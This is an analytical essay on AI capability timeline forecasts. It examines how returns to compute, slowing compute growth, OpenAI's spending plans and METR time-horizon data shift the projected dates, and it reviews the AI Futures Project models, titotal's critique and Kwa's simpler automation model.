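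A negative ρ also puts a ceiling on the horizon. As X grows without limit, the fraction in the formula approaches −1/ρ, which is finite, so developers can't reach a threshold above the ceiling however much compute they buy. A forecast can therefore have no latest date for reaching a threshold, even when the return is always positive.

The next table starts from the reconstructed path in autumn 2027, with 3.4 doublings remaining and a total return of 1, and shows the effect of a return that falls from then on. It understates the effect in the published variant, where the return has been falling since 2018 and is already below its average when compute growth slows.

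| Fall in the return for each tenfold increase in compute | Wait if compute grows 3.4× a year | Wait if compute grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 21% | 2.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 37% | 2.6 years | 7.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4 years | 10.3 years |
| 60% | 6.3 years | 18.8 years |
| 62% or more | never | never |

The wait is the number of compute doublings still needed divided by the number of doublings per year. If each doubling yields less capability, more doublings are needed, and if compute growth slows, each one takes longer, so the two effects multiply. A 50% fall in capability gained per doubling adds 1.5 years to the wait at the old pace of compute growth and 4.5 years at the slower pace.

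The late tail then depends on how often slow compute growth and low returns occur together. If the two are independent, both fall in their worst tenth of outcomes 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 3%. Some correlation is likely because investors react to results.

### Whether the past ratio still holds

Even without falling returns, a forecaster has to choose which years to measure the ratio over. METR's doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for those since 2024. If compute grew 3.4× a year throughout, the total return is about 1.1 for the full series and 2.3 since 2024. If compute growth then slowed to a third of that rate, the horizon would double every 588 days using the full series, or every 267 days using the later figure. Most of the difference between a mild delay and a severe one comes from the choice of starting year.

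The recent trend could be faster for several reasons, which would affect the forecast differently. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made a one-off jump on three measures of ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. The one-off jump would raise the measured ratio but not the future one, whereas a lasting change in the trend would raise both.

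Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the gains of Claude Mythos Preview might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic cannot sustain. In that case, horizon growth and compute growth both rose, and the true ratio between them would be unchanged even if the extra compute was not measured.

METR is confident that training compute did not drive Anthropic's later acceleration, which counts against that explanation. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can't check the cause. OpenAI, whose history Whitfill and colleagues used, shows a much smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно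 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch's own estimate.

Part of the 89-day trend probably also reflects the easy stretch of tasks that Fithian found. A total return somewhat above 1 looks more plausible than 2.3, but the evidence is inconclusive.

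### If algorithms keep their own pace

The assumed link between compute and algorithms affects the forecast more than the choice of years. If algorithms keep improving at their past rate regardless of compute, the last section's formula applies, and horizon growth falls from y to y − r(c − c′). Here r is the fixed-algorithm return, and c and c′ are past and future compute growth. Halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by a fraction r × c/(2y). The three LLaMA slopes that Ho and colleagues measured imply cuts of about 17%, 26% and 29%, and the return of 0.454 implies 28%. The linked model gives a 50% cut for any return.

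The slowdown therefore matters less if each doubling of compute adds less capability. The next table applies both assumptions to the reconstructed path, where compute growth falls to a third of its old rate.

| Assumption | Fixed-algorithm return | One-month horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | any | September 2029 |
| Algorithms independent of compute | 0.2 | early 2030 |
| Algorithms independent of compute | 0.454 | mid-2030 |
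| Algorithms independent of compute | 0.66 | spring 2031 |
| Algorithms follow compute | any | August 2033 |

Raising the return to compute from 0.2 to 0.6 moves the forecast date by just over a year. Assuming that algorithmic progress is linked to compute growth, rather than independent of it, moves the date by about three years at a return of 0.454. The two assumptions give the same date only at a return of 1, where compute accounts for all past horizon growth.

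Whitfill and colleagues tested an intermediate case, where algorithmic progress depends on both compute and research staff. They gave staff a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, and used an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. If staff keep growing at that rate, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%. (Repeating the calculation with compute growing 3.4× to 5× a year gives 42% to 44%.) If staff growth slows along with compute growth, horizon growth falls by the full 50%.

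OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update from November 2026 offers a rough check on the weights. OpenAI asked research staff how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. If those losses are equally bad, compute has a weight of about 0.59 and staff about 0.41. Halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by 46%. The survey covered only 101 people and a hypothetical trade, but it gives no reason to think that compute matters less than Whitfill and colleagues assumed.

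AI labour could weaken the link between compute growth and horizon growth more than human hiring does. The Indian Express reports that in METR's investigation of Anthropic, employees using the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports are often too high. But if effective research labour did grow 10× a year instead of 1.6×, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only 26%, using Whitfill and colleagues' weights. That is about the same cut as when algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute.

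Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a narrower conclusion from the same evidence. More labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without hitting a compute limit, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims that compute is the bottleneck. He still considers a later bottleneck plausible because some algorithms may only work, or only be discovered, at larger scales, and researchers would stop gaining new ones if training runs stopped growing.

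AI labour also runs on compute. OpenAI put the median researcher's daily use of agents in October at $2,400 at list prices, up 62% in a month. If a slowdown limits how many agents a company can run, research labour slows along with compute, and the outcome moves back toward a 50% cut. The linked forecast is best read, then, as the slow end of the plausible range, at least if returns do not fall.

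### OpenAI's spending plans since the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues took their compute projection from a September 2025 news report, and OpenAI's plans have grown since then. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that in February 2026 OpenAI gave investors a target of around $600 billion for compute by 2030, and that a company presentation in July put the figure at about $856 billion. She warns that the two figures may not cover the same spending, because the second includes infrastructure. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reports a figure of $750 billion, also from July.

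Signed contracts support a lower figure. The research firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed agreements and estimated that they come to $614 billion by 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). The estimate assumes that every project goes ahead on schedule, but it leaves out deals that OpenAI has yet to sign.

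Many spending paths fit the reported total, so the next table uses an assumed one. Spending is $50 billion in 2026, grows at the old rate of 2.4× a year for one more year, and then grows at the constant rate that produces the reported total. Operations per dollar increase 1.4× a year, and the last two columns use the linked model with a total return of 1.

| Spending, 2026 to 2030 | Yearly growth in spending after 2027 | Yearly growth in compute after 2027 | Horizon doubling time | One-month horizon |
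|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.08× | 1.5× | 20 months | mid-2033 |
| $614 billion | 1.10× | 1.5× | 19 months | spring 2033 |
| $750 billion | 1.25× | 1.75× | 15 months | early 2032 |
| $856 billion | 1.35× | 1.9× | 13 months | mid-2031 |

The $600 billion path is almost the same as the reconstructed path behind the 2033 date, while $856 billion brings the date forward by two years. In the $614 billion row, spending would reach about $178 billion in 2031, close to Bernstein's peak, which makes the assumed path more believable. But the results are sensitive to the path's starting point. If OpenAI spends only $30 billion in 2026, a total of $856 billion allows much faster growth later, and the one-month horizon arrives in 2030.

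Research compute could grow more slowly than the table assumes, because the totals include compute for serving customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, OpenAI expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Serving that much more business would probably take a growing share of the chips.

Construction times are the other limit. Epoch AI estimates that a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and that one costing $10 billion to $30 billion, with its own power plant, takes two to three years. A company investing around $300 billion would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Spending in the $856 billion path reaches about $300 billion in 2030, so some of those factories would already have to be under construction.

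### Horizons measured since the forecast

The spending plans affect only the years after 2027, so measurements so far can test only the first part of the forecast, where compute still grows at about its old pace. A horizon that doubles every 207 days and reaches 167 hours sometime in 2029 would be between 2 and 7 hours in May 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview that month was at least 16 hours, so the forecast was at least nine months behind. Part of the gap comes from METR's new task set, which lengthened the horizons of strong models. The forecast also used OpenAI's history, while Claude Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model.

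OpenAI's internal data give much shorter horizons. OpenAI reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting an S-shaped curve to each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. Each horizon is an extrapolation from two points, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Naam's figures for 80% success, which cover June to October, show much slower growth.

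The starting point determines how much a compute slowdown still matters. The next table extrapolates from each measurement using a doubling time of 207 days until autumn 2027, and the growth rates from the spending table after that.

| Starting horizon | No slowdown | $856 billion path | $600 billion path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours in May 2026 (METR's tasks) | spring 2028 | autumn 2028 | spring 2029 |
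| 2.2 hours in October 2026 (research tasks at OpenAI) | spring 2030 | autumn 2032 | spring 2035 |

On METR's tasks, models have already come so far toward the target time horizon that the slowdown delays reaching it by six months to a year, compared with the four years that Whitfill and colleagues projected. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the delay is still two to five years, because most of the remaining doublings fall after 2027.

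## The AI Futures Project's forecasts from April 2025 to 2026

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizons of a week and a month, which were only a few doublings away. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will automate all the coding work at an AI company. It estimated in April 2025 that this requires a horizon of 10 years, and in December that it requires 125 years. Both are more than sixteen doublings from the 2025 starting points, so an error in the doubling time accumulates over many more doublings than in Whitfill and colleagues' forecasts.

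The group also changed how it represents that error. In April it drew the doubling time itself from a range of months. In December it estimated how much effective compute a doubling needs and whether later doublings need more or less. (Worked numbers, reconstructions and conversions without a named source are again own calculations.)

### A doubling time drawn from a range

Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A company with one could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

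The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, counting 2,000 working hours to a year. Jurkovic's central figure was 1.5 months.

The AI Futures Project used a log-normal distribution for the doubling time, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months and a stated median of 4.5 months. The range implies a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural log of the doubling time.

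Most of that width comes from the choice of trend. The doubling time was 7 months on METR's long-run trend, 3.5 months on its trend from 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. The fast end of the range therefore depends partly on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had probably underestimated how long the short tasks take.

This model doesn't include the return, but one can calculate it. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that compute accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. If training compute grows 5× a year and the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, the fixed-algorithm return is 0.57. The range of doubling times corresponds to returns from 0.29 to 1.03, which is much wider than the error Whitfill and colleagues found around their estimate of 0.454 because it also covers disagreement about which trend will last.

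The reciprocal of a log-normal quantity is also log-normal, so drawing the doubling time this way gives the same dates as drawing the return from a log-normal distribution with the same log error. This method also almost rules out returns near zero, because the doubling time has only about a 0.3% chance of being more than four times its median. So the late dates in the forecast must come mostly from other inputs, such as the 1,200-year horizon at the top of Lifland's range.

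### The wider range and the dispute about its shape

The more complex model starts from the date when AI systems reach the top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the time needed to close several remaining gaps. For the gap in time horizon, Lifland and Jurkovic drew the doubling time from a log-normal distribution with an 80% range of 0.5 to 18 months. They explained the extra width and the faster median by saying that the trend might have sped up by then, the tasks would be different, and a simple extrapolation might overshoot the milestone.

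This distribution of doubling times has a median of 3 months, a mean of 8 months, a most likely value of about 13 days, and a log error of 1.4. It gives a 22% chance of a doubling time under one month and a 10% chance of one under half a month. In Lifland's version, closing the gap in time horizon takes 18 months, with an 80% range of 2 to 144 months.

At the fast end, a doubling time of half a month means a return of 5.2 under the same assumptions as before, so doubling training compute would make the horizon 36 times as long. No one has measured a return close to that. The comparison with measured returns isn't exact, because Lifland and Jurkovic were describing a hypothetical set of tasks and a trend that might already have accelerated, but one in ten of their draws is at least this extreme.

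One reader objected that a log-normal is the wrong shape for a doubling time and makes very fast growth too likely. They preferred the inverse Gaussian distribution, which describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a fixed level. Lifland compared the two shapes for the narrower range and found them very similar. The next table compares them with the same mean and variance.

| Range for the doubling time | Chance of a value under | Log-normal | Inverse Gaussian |
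|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 9 months | 2 months | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 2.5 to 9 months | 1 month | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 to 18 months | 1 month | 22% | 29% |
| 0.5 to 18 months | 1 week | 4% | 3% |

When the range is wide, the reader's preferred distribution makes a doubling time under one month more likely than the log-normal does, so replacing the log-normal would not have removed the very early dates. The reader later narrowed the objection to the wide range. With so large a spread, the median is far below the mean, and the forecaster's uncertainty produces early dates that no observed trend supports. That criticism applies to any distribution with the same spread.

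Another reader suspected that even the simpler model turned uncertainty into earlier medians, because the fastest scenarios have almost half of the probability. A small mixture model can test this. It assumes a required horizon of exactly 10 years and uses Lifland's weights, which give a 45% probability that later doublings take less time, 45% that they take the same time and 10% that they take more. Without any speed-up from AI research help, the median wait is 5.0 years. Raising the log error of the doubling time from 0.5 to 1.0 moves the median by only about a month, but widens the 80% range from 2.2–13 years to 1.2–21 years.

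### Doublings that take less and less time

In the April model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before if later doublings are easier, and 10% more if they are harder. The next table shows the resulting waits, starting from a 15-minute horizon and a doubling time of 4.5 months, again without any help from AI in research.

| Required horizon | Doublings | Each 10% quicker | All equal | Each 10% slower |
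|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.3 | 2.3 years | 3.5 years | 5.4 years |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 3.1 years | 6.1 years | 14 years |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 3.4 years | 8.7 years | 30 years |

Lifland's range for the required horizon covers a factor of 15,000. Going from one end of the range to the other moves the forecast date by 13 months if doublings get quicker, and by 25 years if they get slower.

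The reason is that the waits form a geometric series, which adds up to a finite total:

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

On this curve the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, whatever threshold the forecaster chooses.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One of its main targets was the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The date at which this curve reaches an infinite horizon does not depend on the starting horizon. When someone started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely year was still 2026, though the median moved to 2035. titotal also objected that the April version had fixed the 10% without any range around it. With the 10-year horizon requirement, using 5% instead delays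 the date by 14 months, and using 15% brings it forward by 9 months.

titotal's other main objection was that past data cannot pick out this curve. Two accelerating curves with three parameters each fitted METR's points about equally well, and one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached a few months. Moss later found much the same with four shapes.

Lifland and his colleagues replied in December 2025. They agreed that they had explained the curve poorly but argued that 45% was too little weight for it. Their main argument was based on how METR rates a task, which is by how long it takes humans. By that measure, an AI system that is better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such a system with finite effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

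They also argued that long tasks depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Once a system has these skills, going from a horizon of one month to two should take less progress than going from one day to two. If each doubling takes 10% less progress than the one before, the increase from one month to two takes 36% less than the increase from one day to two.

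titotal doubted that this holds for language models, because there is much less training material for year-long projects than for short ones. On the April curve, a system would also go from thousand-year to ten-thousand-year tasks in about five weeks, with no obvious reason for such a leap. Lifland and Jurkovic had themselves noted a problem with the argument from infinite horizons: METR counts success rates, so the horizon stays finite as long as success keeps falling on longer tasks.

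The argument for an eventual infinite horizon is fairly strong if one accepts METR's definition, but it gives much less reason to expect the acceleration to start at 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and he conceded that the formula is too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones.

The reply is convincing on the 15-nanosecond test. If doublings get easier because systems are more capable, a lower starting horizon should come with a longer initial doubling time. Starting at 7.5 minutes instead of 15 would mean an initial doubling time of 5 months instead of 4.5, and the infinite horizon would arrive 5 months later. A forecaster who changes the starting horizon therefore has to change the doubling time too, or the starting horizon will not affect when the infinite horizon arrives.

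### Why the medians moved

The April forecasts gave dates much less than five years away because the model also assumes that AI speeds up research. In Lifland's version, the speed of algorithmic progress rises from 1.1 times the 2024 rate at the start to 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrives. titotal ran the model backwards in time and found that it implied AI progress in 2022 was about 0.6 times the 2024 rate. Jurkovic had estimated that AI help made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

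The cause was a mistake in the code, which interpolated the whole speed multiplier instead of only the extra speed. The extra speed was 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end. Halfway through, research ran 3.06 times as fast instead of 1.87 times. If a wait would last 60 months without the speedup, and compute supplies half of progress at an unchanged pace, the mistaken code shortens it to 31 months and the corrected code to 39. The 8-month difference is close to the 9 months that Lifland and Jurkovic report.

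Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from Peter Johnson. Thirteen months of the delay came from assuming stronger diminishing returns to research. Adding a range around the 10% moved the median by one month, so the omission titotal objected to had little effect on it, though it may have affected the extremes. The next table shows Lifland's forecasts over the year. From December on, the target is an "Automated Coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff but does not have to be 30 times faster.

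| Lifland's forecast | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model, April 2025 | October 2025 | August 2027 | 2039 |
| Trend model, May 2025 | April 2026 | February 2029 | 2052 |
| Trend model, code corrected | | November 2029 | |
| RE-Bench model, April 2025 | December 2025 | December 2028 | after 2050 |
| RE-Bench model, May 2025 | February 2026 | March 2030 | 2095 |
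| New model, December 2025 | | late 2030 | 2062 |
| New model, with Lifland's adjustments | mid-2027 | mid-2032 | 2085 |

The May revision moved the trend model's early end by six months, its median by 18 months and its late end by 13 years. All the fixes together lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland's adjusted December forecast is more skewed than a log-normal. Counting from the end of 2025, its early end is 1.5 years away and its median 6.5 years. A log-normal with those values would have its late end 28 years away, in 2054, but Lifland's is 59 years away. He added time for possible mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, and he seems to have judged that such problems could delay automation by decades.

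### Compute needed for each doubling

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both April models. It uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, then simulates how fast effective compute will grow. That growth depends on training compute, experiments, human researchers and the work that AI systems take over. Thomas Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters in the model.

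Converting the horizon's doubling time from months to compute requires the current growth rate of effective compute. Lifland's median estimate of the present doubling time was 5.5 months. He also estimated that effective compute grew about 10,000× from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or four orders of magnitude over 29 months, which is about 45× a year. At that rate, each doubling of the horizon takes 0.76 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or about 5.7× as much.

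As with the returns from model families, an error in the 45× cancels unless growth speeds up or slows down.

Write τ for the cost of the next doubling in orders of magnitude, and d for what the group calls the doubling difficulty growth factor. The next doubling costs τ, the one after it dτ, the third d²τ, and so on. N doublings cost

$$\tau\,(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{N-1}) = \tau\,\frac{1 - d^N}{1 - d}$$

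At d = 1 every doubling takes the same amount, so N doublings take Nτ. Twelve doublings take 12τ at d = 1, 7.2τ at d = 0.9 and 21.4τ at d = 1.1. When d is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only a finite total of τ/(1 − d), which is 10τ at d = 0.9. Lifland's median for d was 0.92, partly because lower values such as 0.7 fit the past poorly.

The April model used the same kind of series but measured the required progress in months at the 2024 rate. In both models, the forecast date then depends on how fast developers make progress.

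With this factor, the forecast again divides by a small uncertain number, now 1 − d instead of the return. Reaching an infinite horizon takes 12.5τ if d is 0.92, 7.7τ if it is 0.87 and 33τ if it is 0.97. If d is 1, the total has no limit, though reaching a finite horizon still takes a finite multiple of τ.

### What the factor does to the date

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026), which introduces a smaller model, reports that changing the growth factor in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date comes from setting the factor to 1, which means each doubling of time horizon takes the same increase in effective compute. Another user who set it to 1 got 2042, perhaps because the other inputs were set differently.

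A simple calculation shows where such a large difference comes from. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 42 minutes. Getting from there to Lifland's 125 years, counted as working years, takes 18.4 doublings. The next table leaves out any acceleration from AI research help. Its last column assumes that growth in effective compute drops to a third of its present pace at the start of 2030.

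| Growth factor d | Cost of 12 doublings | Cost of 18.4 doublings | Automated Coder, growth unchanged | Automated Coder, growth slower from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5.7τ | 6.3τ | autumn 2028 | autumn 2028 |
| 0.9 | 7.2τ | 8.6τ | autumn 2029 | autumn 2029 |
| 0.92 | 7.9τ | 9.8τ | spring 2030 | early 2031 |
| 1 | 12τ | 18.4τ | spring 2034 | early 2043 |
| 1.1 | 21.4τ | 48τ | late 2047 | about 2083 |

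Raising the factor from 0.92 to 1 delays the date by four years with steady growth and by twelve with the slowdown, because the extra doublings then fall in the slow period. The published model also slows the growth of its inputs, because the AI Futures Project expects limits on chips, investment, energy and hiring. This probably explains why its dates at a factor of 1 are so much later than the spring of 2034.

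How much the guessed threshold of 125 years matters also depends on the growth factor. At a growth factor of 0.92, the last doubling before the threshold takes 0.23τ, or a little over a month at the present pace, and misjudging the threshold by a factor of ten changes the date by about four months. At a growth factor of 1, the same mistake changes the date by 18 months, and by more during a slowdown.

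No measurement determines the factor. Lifland describes his estimates as rough intuitions about how much harder longer coding projects are. A factor of 0.92 requires the return to rise with each doubling of the horizon, reaching more than four times its present value at a horizon of 125 years. In the closest evidence, from the Qwen and Llama families, the return instead fell slightly with compute. That finding was weak, though, and those models have horizons much shorter than a month, so it cannot refute an argument about long projects.

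### The return behind the model

The model has no input called the return, but its authors' and Kwa's remarks imply one.

Kwa equated a year of progress with an 8× increase in time horizon and a 45× increase in effective compute. That is 3 doublings of horizon for 5.5 doublings of compute, or about 0.55 horizon doublings per compute doubling. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's horizons rose from 3.5 minutes to about 3.5 hours while effective compute grew 10,000×, which gives 0.45. Lifland's present horizon doubling time of 5.5 months gives 0.40 if effective compute grows 45× a year.

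| Source of the horizon growth | Horizon doubling time | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's yearly 8× | 4.0 months | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 4.9 months | 0.45 |
| Lifland's median for the present | 5.5 months | 0.40 |

All three use effective compute growth of about 45× a year, so they differ only in how fast the horizon grows. The GPT-5 figure depends on METR's January 2026 task set. On the older tasks, the two models were closer together, and the return would have been about 0.35.

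The middle value matches the 0.454 from model families almost exactly, but this is weak support. Whitfill and colleagues used 17.5× a year for growth in effective compute, while the AI Futures figure is 45×, which implies that algorithms contribute about 9× a year instead of 3.5×. With a similar return, faster growth in effective compute makes the horizon grow faster. The AI Futures team's 10,000× is also an estimate that relies partly on capability trends.

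Agreement on today's return also does little to establish when the Automated Coder will arrive. If the growth factor d is 0.92, most of the 18.4 doublings have a higher return than today's. Measuring today's return more precisely would narrow the estimate of τ, but the forecast would remain uncertain because d is uncertain.

### Revenue and uplift as other anchors

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing 4.1× annually. At that rate it reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Like the others, this calculation divides the logarithm of the remaining distance by a growth rate, but it needs neither a return nor a time horizon.

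The revenue-based forecast is sensitive to its assumptions. The date moves to autumn 2033 if revenue grows 3× a year, and to spring 2030 if $10 trillion in revenue is enough. The group gives the method some weight in its overall judgement, but notes that revenue trends change often and that no one knows what revenue would mark the arrival of general AI.

Uplift is the gain in productivity that people get from AI. Kwa argued that measuring it could narrow the range of forecast dates more than measuring horizons, because it tracks automation directly. The AI Futures Project had estimated on its website that uplift at the start of 2026 was equivalent to having 1.6 times as many engineers. Under Kwa's simplifying assumptions, AI was then doing 37.5% of the work. If its share a year earlier was at most 20%, the odds of a task being automated rose at least 2.4-fold in a year. At a 2.4-fold yearly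 rise, automation reaches 95% when the horizon reaches 14 years, far short of 125 years. Kwa concluded that dates as late as 2049 deserve less weight.

Lifland doubted that uplift would give much tighter ranges, and the exchange offers some support for that view. The 1.6 figure for uplift was out of date and should have been 1.8. Using 1.8 in the same calculation lowers the required horizon from 14 years to about one year. Raising the uplift by an eighth therefore removes almost four doublings, or 20 months at Lifland's current doubling time. Both sides agreed that better data might make uplift the more useful measure by the end of 2026.

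### Newer measurements in the December model

METR's 2026 measurements show how the December model responds to new data. In May, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours, which is 2.5 doublings above Claude Opus 4.5 in under six months. A doubling time of 5.5 months predicts about one doubling in that time.

At a growth factor of 0.92, the higher starting point moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from spring 2030 to autumn 2029, if one also shortens the doubling time to match the new horizon. At a factor of 1, the forecast moves from spring 2034 to late summer 2033. So a much better result than expected makes both dates less than a year earlier, while the dates for the two growth factors are about four years apart.

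The acceleration is harder to explain. Horizons can grow faster because later doublings need less compute, because AI systems are speeding up research, or because developers are using more compute than before. METR attributed most of the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic to AI help with research. In January 2026, Lifland's median for the speed-up in software research had been 1.1×.

If effective compute keeps growing 1.9 times as fast as the December model's present pace, and every doubling of the time horizon requires the same proportional increase in effective compute, a 4-hour horizon in May 2026 leads to the Automated Coder in early 2030. If effective compute instead grows at the model's present pace and the growth factor is 0.92, so that each doubling requires 8% fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last, the Automated Coder arrives in autumn 2029. The two explanations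 give nearly the same date, so past progress alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

A burst of progress could mean that each doubling of capability takes less compute or that research has sped up, and the difference matters if compute becomes scarce. In the first case, each doubling would still take less compute, but faster research depends on having compute for experiments and for the AI systems doing the work. A forecaster who treats the same burst as evidence for both would predict an Automated Coder in early 2028, and titotal had warned against counting the acceleration twice in this way.

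## Two simulation models of 2026 and the inputs they draw independently

Thomas Kwa's smaller alternative to the AI Futures Model does not use time horizons. METR (2026) published it in February as a research note. It has eight parameters and forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the work in AI research and development. Kwa gives a median of late 2032 in his summary and mid-2032 in his list of results. He puts little weight on the exact date because he had not thought much about the parameter values.

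In October, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published a simulation of whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself. Both models draw their uncertain inputs independently of one another, but some of those inputs depend on the same measurements. (Worked numbers and reconstructions without a named source are again own calculations.)

### The return in Kwa's model

Kwa's measure of capability is f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The odds of automation are f/(1 − f), so they are 1 when AI can do half the tasks and 99 when it can do 99% of them. In the model, the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute E:

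$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = v\,(\ln E - \ln E_{\text{half}})$$

E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Each doubling of effective compute multiplies the odds of automation by 2^v, so v is a fixed-algorithm return defined on those odds instead of the time horizon.

Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks so quickly that only human work limits the pace of research. When AI can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and get through twice as much. How much algorithms improve then depends on this increased human effort, on compute, and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

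If effective compute grows at a constant rate g, the wait until the share rises from f₀ to f₁ is

$$T = \frac{1}{v}\times\frac{1}{g}\left(\ln\frac{f_1}{1-f_1} - \ln\frac{f_0}{1-f_0}\right)$$

Kwa starts with algorithms improving 5× a year and compute growing 2.6× a year, which together multiply effective compute by 13 each year, or 2.57 log points. He puts the share of automated tasks in January 2026 between 25% and 50%. Going from the middle of that range, 37.5%, to 99% takes 7.4 doublings of the odds, or 5.1 log points. If the log odds rise by v for each log point of effective compute, this takes about 2.0/v years at the starting growth rates.

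Kwa gives a range of 1.5 to 4.2 for 1/v. Across that range, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

| 1/v | Rise in the odds for each doubling of effective compute | Wait at constant growth | Date at constant growth | Date with Kwa's slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59% | 3.0 years | end of 2028 | end of 2028 |
| 2.85 (midpoint) | 28% | 5.7 years | autumn 2031 | early 2033 |
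| 3.6 | 21% | 7.2 years | early 2033 | late 2035 |
| 4.2 | 18% | 8.4 years | spring 2034 | early 2038 |

The last column reconstructs Kwa's full model with the other parameters in the middle of their ranges. Compute growth drops to 2× a year in 2029 and keeps falling slowly, staff growth drops from 2× to 1.1×, and algorithms get harder to improve. The reconstructed midpoint is a few months after Kwa's median. The reconstruction also agrees with his sensitivity analysis, in which the date reaches 2036 only when 1/v is above 3.6.

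The choice of 99% matters too. At constant growth and the midpoint of 1/v, AI reaches 90% after 3.0 years and 99.9% after 8.2.

### What a range on the reciprocal does

The wait is proportional to 1/v, so a symmetric range for 1/v gives a symmetric range of dates. At constant growth, the ends of Kwa's range are each 2.7 years from the midpoint. The skew in his full model comes from the slowdown, which puts the late end five years after the central date and the early end four years before it.

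The upper limit of 4.2 also means that v cannot fall below 0.24, so the forecast has no long tail. If Kwa had put a symmetric range on v with the same endpoints, its central value would have been 0.45. The central wait would then have been 4.4 years instead of 5.7 at constant growth, and about two years shorter with his slowdown.

Kwa uses triangular distributions, which rise from zero to a peak and fall back to zero. The next table uses an assumed peak at the midpoint and adds a normal distribution for v with the same relative error of 0.19.

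| Where the uncertainty goes | Median wait | 95% range | Longest possible wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular on 1/v (Kwa's choice) | 5.7 years | 3.6 to 7.8 years | 8.4 years |
| Triangular on v, same ends | 4.4 years | 3.2 to 7.0 years | 8.4 years |
| Normal on v | 5.7 years | 4.1 to 9.1 years | none |

With a relative error this small, the normal distribution moves the late end by only 1.3 years. Whether the error is that small matters more, and Kwa describes the ranges as educated guesses based on other timeline models and on asking people. David Rein, also of METR, prefers a range of 2.1 to 4.2 for 1/v, which moves the central date seven months later and leaves the late end unchanged.

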